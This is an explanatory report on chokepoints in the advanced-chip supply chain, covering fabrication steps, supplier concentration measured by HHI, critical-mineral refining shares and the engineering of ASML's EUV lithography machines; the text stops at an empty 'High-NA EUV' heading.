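# Concentration in the semiconductor supply chain: lithography, minerals and intellectual property as barriers to entry

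## How an advanced chip is made and which supplies it needs

An advanced computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, the microscopic switches a computer uses to store and process information. No company or country makes one alone. Designers in the United States, factories in Taiwan and South Korea, chemical and equipment firms in Japan, and a machine builder in the Netherlands each do part of the work. At some steps, one firm or a handful supplies the whole world. A step is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can stop production at later steps. Concern about chokepoints centres on the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, the minerals that a few countries refine, and intellectual property, the know-how that firms keep from competitors by law or secrecy.

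An AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, depends on nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*, a guide for policy makers, divides the work into design, wafer production, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. These four stages greatly simplify the process. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites counts of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

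### Design and the silicon wafer

Engineers at a firm such as NVIDIA first decide what the accelerator must do. They then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn those requirements into a layout of transistors and wires and to check that it will work, since nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. To save time, they also license ready-made circuit blocks, called IP cores, such as processor cores and memory interfaces. Design requires little physical plant, but the OECD attributes about half of the supply chain's value added to it. A newcomer to EDA needs more than rival software because, as Marciniak points out, engineers have to qualify the tools, the circuit libraries and the factory's process specifications together.

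NVIDIA designs its chips but does not make them. It sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A chip factory is called a fab.

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Wafer makers melt purified silicon in a quartz crucible, dip a small seed crystal into the melt and pull it slowly upward while rotating it, so that the silicon solidifies around it as a single cylindrical crystal. They then slice the cylinder into discs. The melt is hotter than 1,400°C, and at that temperature any impurities in the crucible would leach into the silicon, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*. The crucible must therefore also be very pure, and it is used only once.

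### Printing the pattern

A fab builds a chip layer by layer, repeating one cycle many times. Machines deposit a thin film of material on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. In the next step, lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects light off one, to project a reduced image of the pattern onto the photoresist. With the most common type of resist, the light softens the exposed areas, and a developer washes them away. Etching tools then remove the uncovered film. In some layers the fab implants atoms of elements such as boron or phosphorus to change how the silicon conducts, and in others it fills the etched features with metal. The fab strips off the remaining resist, polishes the surface and repeats the cycle.

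Light spreads as it passes fine detail, and long waves spread more than short ones, so the wavelength limits how small a pattern a machine can print in one exposure. Chipmakers now rely on these types of lithography:

- DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light, in its most capable form laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).
- Immersion DUV uses the same 193-nanometre light but puts water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image.
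- EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, which almost every solid absorbs, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors.

A fab without EUV can still print lines finer than a single DUV exposure allows by splitting one layer into several passes, a method called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes time and increases the risk of misalignment. One EUV exposure can replace three or four patterning cycles at the 7-nanometre node, according to *The world’s most complex machine* (2026), Works in Progress' history of the Dutch lithography firm ASML. Fabs that use EUV still print the coarser layers of the same chip with DUV.

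A node is a generation of chipmaking process, and its name (7 nm, 5 nm, 2 nm) no longer measures any one feature on the chip. Newer nodes have smaller, more densely packed transistors, which switch faster and waste less energy. To switch a transistor, the circuit must charge or discharge a tiny capacitor, and the energy lost each time is about ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. A smaller transistor has a smaller capacitance, so less charge has to move. Because the voltage is squared, cutting it by 10 per cent saves 19 per cent of the switching energy. The gains per generation have shrunk since the mid-2000s, when engineers found that they could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current while switched off. These gains still matter for AI because a builder confined to an older node needs more chips and more electricity to do the same computation.

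The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, the fraction of flawless dies (the individual chips before the fab cuts them apart) is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of one-square-centimetre dies are flawless, compared with 45 per cent of eight-square-centimetre dies, which are about the size of a large accelerator. Designers recover some of the loss by including spare circuit blocks, but an inexperienced fab still struggles most with the large chips that AI uses. An advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and it produces *AI accelerators* at an economic yield only after specialists have tuned the process. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this know-how as hard for others to replicate.

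### Testing, memory and packaging

The fab tests the dies while they are still on the wafer, and a saw then cuts them apart. An accelerator die is of little use on its own, because it can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Memory makers therefore stack several memory dies and connect them vertically to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the accelerator.

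Advanced packaging places the compute die and the HBM stacks close together in one unit. In the best-known process, TSMC's CoWoS, the dies sit side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, which rests on a larger base called the package substrate. Packaging used to be the cheap end of the business, but it now affects how fast data moves, how well heat escapes and how many expensive parts are wasted. If a package holds eight HBM stacks and each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving assembly, about 8 in every 100 packages will contain a bad stack. After final tests, contract manufacturers mount the finished packages on boards and build them into servers.

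The table lists the main suppliers at each step. It draws on Marciniak and, for lithography and resist coating, on Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a survey of lesser-known chokepoints. Concentration varies considerably between steps. Design software is much less concentrated than memory and packaging by the measure used in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Step or supply | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
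|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
| Licensed processor cores | Arm | United Kingdom (Japanese owner) |
| Accelerator design | NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO | Japan |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical | Japan |
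| High-purity gases | Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products | Europe, United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Resist-coating tools | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan |
| Deposition and etching tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Inspection and measurement tools | KLA | United States |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
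| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung | Taiwan, United States, South Korea |
| Package substrates | Ibiden, Shinko Electric | Japan |

Firms in different rows of the table cannot replace one another. For example, a fab with a full set of etching tools but no resist coater cannot make chips.

### Materials and where they end up

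Chipmaking uses materials from very different sources. Miners extract tungsten and rare-earth ores, fluorspar (calcium fluoride) and quartz. Refiners recover gallium and germanium only as by-products of producing other materials. Gallium comes mostly from processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), an annual commodity sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS). Germanium comes mainly from zinc-refining residues, and some comes from coal ash. Gas companies distil neon from air and separate helium from natural gas. Photoresist and hydrofluoric acid are manufactured chemicals, and the acid is made from fluorspar.

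Few of these substances remain in an AI chip. Its compute die consists mostly of silicon, insulating layers and metal wiring, chiefly copper. It also contains tungsten, which fills the tiny contacts that link the transistors to the wiring above. Fabs usually deposit the tungsten from a gaseous compound of tungsten and fluorine. This is a small use of the metal. Saloum (2026) estimates in *Tungsten* that 60 per cent of American consumption goes into hard carbide parts for cutting and wear resistance.

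Fabs use germane, a gas containing germanium, to grow a silicon-germanium alloy in parts of advanced transistors, but an accelerator contains only a trace of the metal. Early transistors were made of germanium, until high-purity silicon began to replace it in the 1970s, according to the USGS's *Germanium Statistics and Information*. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) now lists fibre optics and infrared optics as the leading American uses, ahead of semiconductors and solar cells.

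Other materials do their work during production and leave no deliberate trace in the product:

- **High-purity quartz** forms the crucibles for molten silicon. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, defines it as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and the purest comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.
- **Photoresist** carries the printed pattern for the length of one cycle.
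- **Fluorine chemicals** clean wafers and etch films. Londono (2026), in *Fluorspar*, calls hydrofluoric acid essential to both tasks.
- **Neon** makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines. Semiconductors took 32 per cent of American neon in 2025, by the estimate of Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, and lamps took more.
- **Helium** cools wafers inside etching tools and carries other gases. In the United States semiconductors share 17 per cent of consumption with fibre optics and controlled atmospheres.

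The rare earths, a group of 17 metals, matter mainly for chipmaking equipment. The USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) lists magnets as their leading use worldwide, and motors with strong magnets position wafers quickly and precisely. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites press reports that ASML depends on rare earths from China for key components. Chip production also uses yttrium oxide films as protective and insulating layers, according to PC Gamer's *A vital rare earth element you've probably never heard of has surged*, and polishing slurries can contain cerium oxide.

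Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen, mostly to make lasers, light-emitting diodes, radio chips and efficient power converters. Schnebele also lists high-performance computers among the uses of gallium-based circuits, but these circuits sit alongside the silicon processor. A gallium shortage would affect an AI data centre's optical links and power supplies, not the accelerator's compute die.

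A material's weight is a poor guide to its importance in chipmaking. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) cites an assessment of an NVIDIA A100 card in which the heat sink and circuit board accounted for nearly all the depletion of metal resources, and the chip for very little. Yet a fab cannot make that chip without a few grams of resist and a supply of clean acid, and a replacement from a new supplier may need long testing before the fab will trust it.

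### How the law protects know-how

Machines and materials can be bought, at least in principle. The knowledge of how to use them is harder to obtain, and firms protect it in several ways:

- A **patent** gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from filing, in exchange for publishing how it works.
- A **trade secret** is valuable information, such as the settings of an etching process, that the law protects for as long as its owner takes care to keep it confidential.
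- **Copyright** protects the particular form of a work, including the code of design software, but not the ideas behind it.
- A **contract**, such as a software licence, binds the customer who signs it to terms on who may use a product, where and for what.

A single product often has more than one of these protections. A design program can contain patented methods and copyrighted code, and be available only under a licence. The *Business* section of NVIDIA's annual report describes licence and development agreements as how customers can build the company's intellectual property into their own products. None of these protections covers tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire by running a process and that documents do not fully convey, so competitors do not gain it when a patent expires.

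This supply chain raises three questions. Why do so few firms and countries supply the critical machines, refined minerals and know-how? What keeps others from joining them? Who can build advanced computing hardware as a result?

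## Market statistics: how few suppliers each step has

Economists often measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's share of the market, add the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share as a fraction, s₂ the second's, and so on. A monopoly scores 10,000. A firm with 90 per cent of a market contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100 points. The rest of the market can add at most 100 points, if a single rival holds the other 10 per cent, so the index must lie between 8,100 and 8,200. Because squaring gives large suppliers most of the weight, analysts can estimate the index without knowing much about the small ones.

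Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. An index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal suppliers, and 8,100 to about 1.2. Under the merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, the score that between five and six equal suppliers would produce. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. The agencies use this threshold to decide which mergers deserve scrutiny, not to judge whether a country's supplies are secure.

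### Chips, memory and machines

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu applied the index to the whole AI supply chain, using shares from market research firms, industry bodies and the USGS. Akimitsu squared only the shares of suppliers each source names individually, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too low. The scores also vary in quality. For example, the gallium score uses official statistics, while the score for cloud computing (rented computing power) uses revenue as a substitute for installed capacity.

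| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

For several other steps, Akimitsu gives only the share of the leading firm or firms. One firm sells about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, which puts the index at roughly 7,400 or more. Five firms sell 90 per cent of silicon wafers, but that total narrows the index much less. The five would contribute 1,620 points if their shares were equal, but 3,825 if one held 60 per cent and the other four split the remaining 30 equally.

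The memory score matches the shares for the last quarter of 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, and it was out of date within months. By the second quarter of 2026 SK hynix had 50 per cent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, which gives a score of about 3,900. A year earlier, when SK hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15, the score was about 4,760. A supplier with a large share of this market can lose some of it within a year. But Samsung, which more than doubled its share, already made HBM, and the market still has only three suppliers.

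Each score also depends on how the market is defined. HBM is a type of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. For DRAM as a whole, Counterpoint Research's shares for the same quarter give an index of about 2,750, partly because the Chinese firm CXMT had 10 per cent, up from 4 per cent a year before. CXMT does not appear among the HBM suppliers. The narrower market is the relevant one because an accelerator designer cannot use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM.

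Lithography gives a similar result. Lin reports that Nikon had 43 per cent of the market for dry 193-nanometre DUV machines and 9 per cent for immersion machines, and ASML supplied the rest. Those shares imply scores of about 5,100 and 8,400, against 10,000 for EUV. A fab that needs only dry machines therefore has a real choice of supplier.

The packaging score needs more caution because it covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own process, so TSMC's share is high by definition. Including the advanced packaging that ASE, Amkor and Samsung do would lower the index. The narrow score is the better measure of concentration only to the extent that designers cannot move an accelerator to one of those firms without redesigning it.

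### Lesser-known tools and supplies

Many less prominent inputs have only one to three important suppliers. Lin took the shares below from the Supply Chain Explorer, an online database by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Input | Main suppliers | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Resist-coating tools for advanced lithography | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
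| Advanced photomasks | Firms in Japan (53%), the United States (40%) and Taiwan (7%) | 100% |
| Electron-beam pattern-writing tools | JEOL, NuFlare (Japan) | 91% |
| Laser pattern-writing tools | Mycronic (Sweden) | 97% |
| Electrochemical coating tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States) | 100% |
| Rapid thermal processing tools | Applied Materials, Mattson, Veeco (United States) | 90% |
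| Dry etching tools for insulating layers | Tokyo Electron (Japan), Lam Research (United States) | 96% |
| Wafer bonding and aligning tools | EV Group (Austria), SUSS MicroTec (Germany) | 96% |

Pattern-writing tools draw a design directly with a beam. They are too slow to mass-produce chips, but mask makers use them to make the masks whose patterns faster machines copy onto wafers. Most of the leading suppliers of masks, mask-writing tools and resist coaters are Japanese, as are the main makers of photoresist.

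These figures date from around 2021. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* later added 2024 data and shares for individual companies. Lin expected no dramatic changes from that update. The Observatory has since issued a version with 2025 data.

A high market share is a weak barrier to entry if the product is easy to make. Japanese firms had 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, which move wafers between tools, but the database describes the technology as relatively simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make wafer handlers. Lin draws a similar conclusion about the furnaces that grow silicon crystals. Rapid thermal processing tools are a more serious chokepoint despite a similar share, because fabs need them at several critical steps.

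Country shares also depend on how analysts assign each firm a nationality. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* uses the headquarters of the ultimate parent company, not the place of production. Arm would be Japanese by that rule, but Lin lists its 43 per cent share of the market for licensed chip designs as British. A government that wants to know whose export laws apply needs both the owner's nationality and the factory's location, which a single national share does not provide.

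### Minerals

Akimitsu's mineral scores are calculated by country, not by firm, so all of China's output counts as one supplier's. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) lists 16 gallium plants in China. If all 16 were the same size and had separate owners, a firm-level index for gallium would be only about 600, well below the American threshold. The country-level score of 9,804 is still the right one for judging exposure to an export ban, since one government can stop shipments from every plant, but it is a poor guide to whether Chinese producers compete on price.

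China's share also depends on what analysts count. The USGS study puts China at 98 per cent of primary gallium output in 2023 but 91 per cent of production capacity. Over 2020–2023 China averaged 68 per cent of gallium exports by value and supplied only 19 per cent of American consumption. The 19 per cent figure greatly understates American dependence on China. Canada was the largest source of American gallium imports in 2021–2024, according to Schnebele, and Germany was another major source, but neither was producing primary gallium. Their exports must have come from imported metal, scrap or stocks, and some of that metal was probably Chinese.

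Schnebele's figures for 2025 confirm the 99 per cent share of output. They also put capacity outside China at about 120,000 kilograms a year, of which producers used only 9,000. The unused capacity equals about an eighth of world output, but some of it has been idle for a decade or more, so its owners may not be able to restart it quickly.

For most other minerals, newer figures are close to Akimitsu's. The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its annual minerals outlook in July 2026. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin, lists the agency's estimates of China's share of refining as 76 per cent for cobalt, 94 per cent for battery-grade graphite and 47 per cent for copper, all within three points of the shares Akimitsu used. Saloum's tonnages give China 79 per cent of tungsten mining in 2025, the same as Akimitsu's figure,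 but the match only confirms the arithmetic because both figures rest on USGS data.

Estimates for the rare earths differ more. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts China's mine output at 270,000 tonnes in 2025, which is 69 per cent of the world total that Akimitsu uses, but BOFIT gives 59 per cent. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that China's share of refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, after new projects began in the United States and output rose in Malaysia. An 85 per cent share gives a minimum index of about 7,200, compared with Akimitsu's 8,100. However, a separate IEA risk assessment puts China's share of refined rare earths at over 90 per cent. The lower figure probably covers only the four metals used in magnets, for which BOFIT reports 84 per cent. Chipmakers also need yttrium,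 and a total for magnet metals does not show who supplies it.

Rare earths are also an exception to the recent rise in refining concentration. For the other minerals that the IEA tracks most closely, the leading country's average share of refining rose from 70 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025.

Germanium has no reliable score. The USGS study puts China's share of refined output in 2023 at 77 per cent, but only by assuming that world production was the same as in 2020. Tolcin gives no world share for 2025 because most producers do not publish their output.

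### Reserves, mines and refineries

A country might dominate a mineral because it has most of the ore, or because it built most of the mines and refineries. Akimitsu also calculated the index for reserves to separate these explanations. Reserves are the part of known deposits that miners could extract profitably with current prices and technology.

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
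|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | not measured |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

In every case reserves are the least concentrated step, and where Akimitsu gives a figure for refining, refining is the most concentrated. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the metal, most of it mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths and produces almost none of either. The USGS study found the same gap between reserves and production for fluorspar, the source of the hydrofluoric acid that fabs use. China mined 63 per cent of the world's fluorspar in 2023 with 24 per cent of the reserves.

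Gallium does not fit the table because it has no ore of its own. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of it, over a thousand times annual output, although refineries could recover only part of that.

Akimitsu concludes that people built this concentration and that industrial policy can therefore change it. The evidence supports the first claim, at least for refining, since cobalt ore from the Congo does not have to be refined in China. But how easily a new refinery could compete depends on the economics of refining.

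The comparison is weaker for chips, because Akimitsu classes all four minerals with complete figures as inputs to power supply and data centres, not to the chips themselves. Cobalt is also a partial exception, because half of its reserves are in one country.

Reserve figures are also unstable. USGS data put China's rare-earth reserves at 44 million tonnes for both 2023 and 2025, but China's share of the world total rose from 40 to 52 per cent because the world estimate fell from about 110 million tonnes to 85 million. For tungsten, Saloum gives Australia 570,000 tonnes of reserves, but only 220,000 tonnes meet the reporting code that Australian mining companies follow or an equivalent standard. Changes of this size would alter the reserve scores but would not reverse the order of the stages.

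### Firms at the centre of the network

Market shares describe each step separately. In *Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain*, Graham, Dani and Gregoriou (2026) instead used a Bloomberg database to map 140 supply links among 122 firms. They then calculated each firm's betweenness centrality, which measures how often the firm lies on the shortest route between two others. A firm scores highly if it connects many companies that have no other short route between them.

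TSMC had the highest score, at 4,850. The three design-software firms followed, with 2,848 for Siemens EDA (listed under its old name, Mentor), 2,441 for Cadence and 2,378 for Synopsys. Tokyo Electron, Lam Research and NVIDIA came next. ASML was last of the eight firms that the study calls bottlenecks, with 1,201.

This order conflicts with the HHI scores, in which EUV machines are at the maximum and design software has the lowest score of any chipmaking step. The results differ because centrality rises with the number of firms that a company connects. Design-software companies sell to many customers, while ASML has links to only 15 firms in the network. Centrality does not account for whether a customer could find a replacement. Graham and colleagues considered that separately and concluded that TSMC and ASML are the most critical bottlenecks. They classed Cadence and Synopsys as non-critical,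 reasoning that customers have alternatives, but this is hard to reconcile with their own description of how costly it is to switch design tools.

The choice of eight firms is partly a judgement. The statistical cut-off method selected 15, and the researchers shortened the list after inspecting the curve of scores. The database covers only disclosed relationships between major listed companies at one point in time, so it would miss a small private firm that is the only maker of some part for ASML's machines.

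## Engineering evidence: what a rival to the EUV machine would have to reproduce

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines would matter little if another firm could easily build one or if chipmakers could do without them. A formula from optics shows how much a chipmaker loses without EUV. The machine is hard to copy because several of its parts work close to the limit of what engineers can make or measure.

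### The resolution formula

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure is:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, here means the half-pitch, which is the width of one line in a pattern of equally wide lines and gaps. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer. It equals n sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer. In air or a vacuum, NA cannot exceed 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 for 193-nanometre light, which allows water-immersion machines to reach an NA of 1.35.

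The factor k₁ covers everything else that engineers can improve, such as the illumination angle, the mask shapes and the resist. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) gives the physical limit of k₁ as 0.25. A fine pattern splits light into separate beams, and the optics must catch at least two of them to form an image. Below the limit, the beams spread too far apart for the optics to catch two.

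| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

High-NA EUV machines are the newest type and have larger optics. Slides by ZEISS (2024), the German firm that makes the optics for ASML, give slightly more cautious figures of 13 nanometres for standard EUV and 8 for High-NA. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than DUV's, but its lines are only 3.5 times finer because its mirrors focus a much narrower cone of light than an immersion lens does.

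### How multipatterning works

A fab with immersion machines can print a half-pitch as small as 43 nanometres in one exposure. To reach 21 nanometres, about half that, it can put every other line on one mask and the remaining lines on a second. It prints the first set, etches it into a layer underneath, applies fresh resist and prints the second set in the gaps. Reaching EUV's 12 nanometres would take four such passes.

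Every pass needs its own mask and another round of coating, exposure, development and etching. Each extra pass can also ruin the chip. If every extra pass spoiled 1 per cent of chips, three extra passes on each of ten layers would leave 74 per cent intact.

The passes must also line up, and engineers call any misalignment between them overlay error. If each pass lands a random 2 nanometres off target, the distance between neighbouring lines from different passes varies by about 2.8 nanometres (2 × √2). That hardly matters in a 43-nanometre gap, but it is nearly a quarter of a 12-nanometre one. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, combines overlay error with variations in line width into a single measure, edge placement error, and says that even a slight deviation can make a whole chip fail.

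Self-aligned multipatterning avoids part of the alignment problem. The fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two finer lines. The thickness of the film sets their spacing, so the fab does not have to align a second set. But the method produces only regular parallel lines, and to turn them into a circuit, the fab must cut them using further masks that must be aligned.

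### Making the light

ASML's machines make EUV light by vaporising tin. A generator shoots molten droplets into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. ASML gives the rate as 50,000 droplets a second, which means they fly 1.4 millimetres apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger one then turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* puts the temperature at around 220,000°C. Tin atoms that have lost up to 13 electrons emit radiation that includes the required wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

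The German firm TRUMPF supplies the lasers. The droplet generator comes from the United States, where ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013.

Most of the energy used to generate EUV light is wasted. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (2026), a study of alternative lasers, puts the efficiency of today's carbon dioxide lasers at about 3 per cent and their power consumption at nearly a megawatt. A recent high-power source converted 6 to 7 per cent of the laser energy into usable EUV light. At those rates, a megawatt of electricity produces about 30 kilowatts of laser light and 2 kilowatts of EUV.

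A rival could gain only so much light by raising the laser's power, because the plasma absorbs some of the light it emits. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) relates the output to the plasma's density, size and electric charge, which engineers have to tune by adjusting the laser and the target together. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, ASML's own account of the project, describes reaching 250 watts as the main challenge in developing the source.

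### The collector and the vacuum

A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the EUV light and focuses it at the entrance to the rest of the machine. It sits close to exploding tin, and any tin that settles on it makes it reflect less light. ASML protects it with a flow of hydrogen, which turns stray tin into a gas that pumps can remove. Collectors now typically last well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Part of the solution came from work with TSMC on smaller tin droplets. Works in Progress reports that halving the droplets' size produced much less debris while keeping EUV output the same.

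Air absorbs EUV light, so the whole optical path has to be in a near-vacuum. Many ordinary materials, including some plastics and glues, release vapours in a vacuum, and these can leave deposits on the mirrors. Hofman quotes Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, on how working in a vacuum restricted which materials engineers could use and how they had to clean them. A rival would have to solve this problem for every cable, motor and sensor inside the chamber.

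### The mirrors

No single surface reflects much EUV light at a steep angle. ZEISS therefore coats each mirror with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the weak reflections from all the pairs add up. Together they return about 70 per cent of the light.

The mirror under the coating must be very smooth. Slides by Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) report roughness of 42 to 61 picometres (trillionths of a metre) after polishing, less than a third of the width of a silicon atom. The mirror's overall shape matters as much, because errors in it distort the image and shift it sideways. ZEISS says that if one of its mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, the highest bump would be 0.1 millimetres. It also claims that one of the mirrors could steer a laser onto a golf ball on the Moon, which would require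 controlling the mirror's tilt to about a tenth of a billionth of a radian.

A mirror maker can correct only the errors it can measure, and ZEISS had to develop new measuring equipment for High-NA mirrors. A rival that bought a good polishing machine would therefore still have to build the measuring instruments. It would also learn slowly from its mistakes, because each mirror takes around a year to make.

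### The mask, the stages and the resist

In EUV the mask is also a multilayer mirror, with an absorbing pattern on top. Light has to strike it at an angle, normally 6 degrees, so that the reflected beam does not return along the incoming path. At this angle the raised pattern casts small shadows, which mask designers have to compensate for. The projection optics reproduce the pattern on the wafer at a quarter of its size on the mask.

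The machine lights only a narrow strip at a time, so it moves the mask and the wafer through the beam together, with the mask moving exactly four times as fast. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer gets about 16 seconds, in which the machine has to expose more than 80 areas, called fields, at roughly a fifth of a second each. To save time, it measures one wafer while it exposes another. The stages that carry the mask and wafer have to accelerate hard yet stay in step to within a nanometre. Magnets hold them up, because they cannot float on a cushion of air in a vacuum. Hofman lists stages, mask handlers and sensors among the parts that ASML buys from the United States.

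Photoresist is harder to expose evenly with EUV light than with 193-nanometre light. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy, so the same dose contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. At the dose ASML uses to rate its standard machine, 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons arrive on each square nanometre, and the thin resist absorbs only some of them. By chance, a few spots receive too little light and others too much, which can leave a contact closed or join two wires. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, cites a requirement that fewer than 3 contacts in 100 billion fail. A larger dose reduces the randomness but takes longer to deliver. A rival machine builder would not have to invent the resist, because chipmakers buy it separately from chemical firms.

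### From source power to wafers per hour

After the collector, the light in a standard EUV machine reflects off four mirrors that shape the beam, then the mask, then six projection mirrors. That makes eleven surfaces. If each reflects 70 per cent, the share that reaches the wafer is:

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent

Engineers measure source power after the collector, so the calculation of how much of it reaches the wafer counts eleven surfaces. Including the collector as a twelfth would reduce the share to 1.4 per cent.

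The losses multiply from mirror to mirror, so small shortcomings in the coatings waste a lot of light. If each of a rival's mirrors reflected 65 per cent of the light instead of 70, only 0.9 per cent would reach the wafer, and the rival would need more than twice the source power to compensate.

Real machines deliver much less than 2 per cent. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre takes 21 joules. At 220 wafers an hour, that averages 1.3 watts. Es'kin and colleagues report that commercial sources provide more than 400 watts, and van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, gives a figure of up to 600. So only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the source's output usefully exposes the wafer. Imperfect coatings and light that misses the exposed strip probably explain part of the difference. The machine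 also cannot use the light while it moves from one field to the next or changes wafers.

Source power limits output because every part of the wafer needs its full dose. With weaker light, the stage has to scan more slowly to accumulate enough pulses, as Laser Focus World's *OPTICS FOR SCANNING* explains. With 250 watts, ASML's machines could expose 125 wafers an hour. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025 and expects it to raise output to about 330 an hour by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade* (2026). Four times the power would give 2.6 times the wafers, because a brighter source doesn't speed up wafer handling. The new source uses around 100,000 droplets a second. The headline of heise's *EUV Lithography* gives 300,000 laser shots a second, which would be three for each droplet.

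### High-NA EUV

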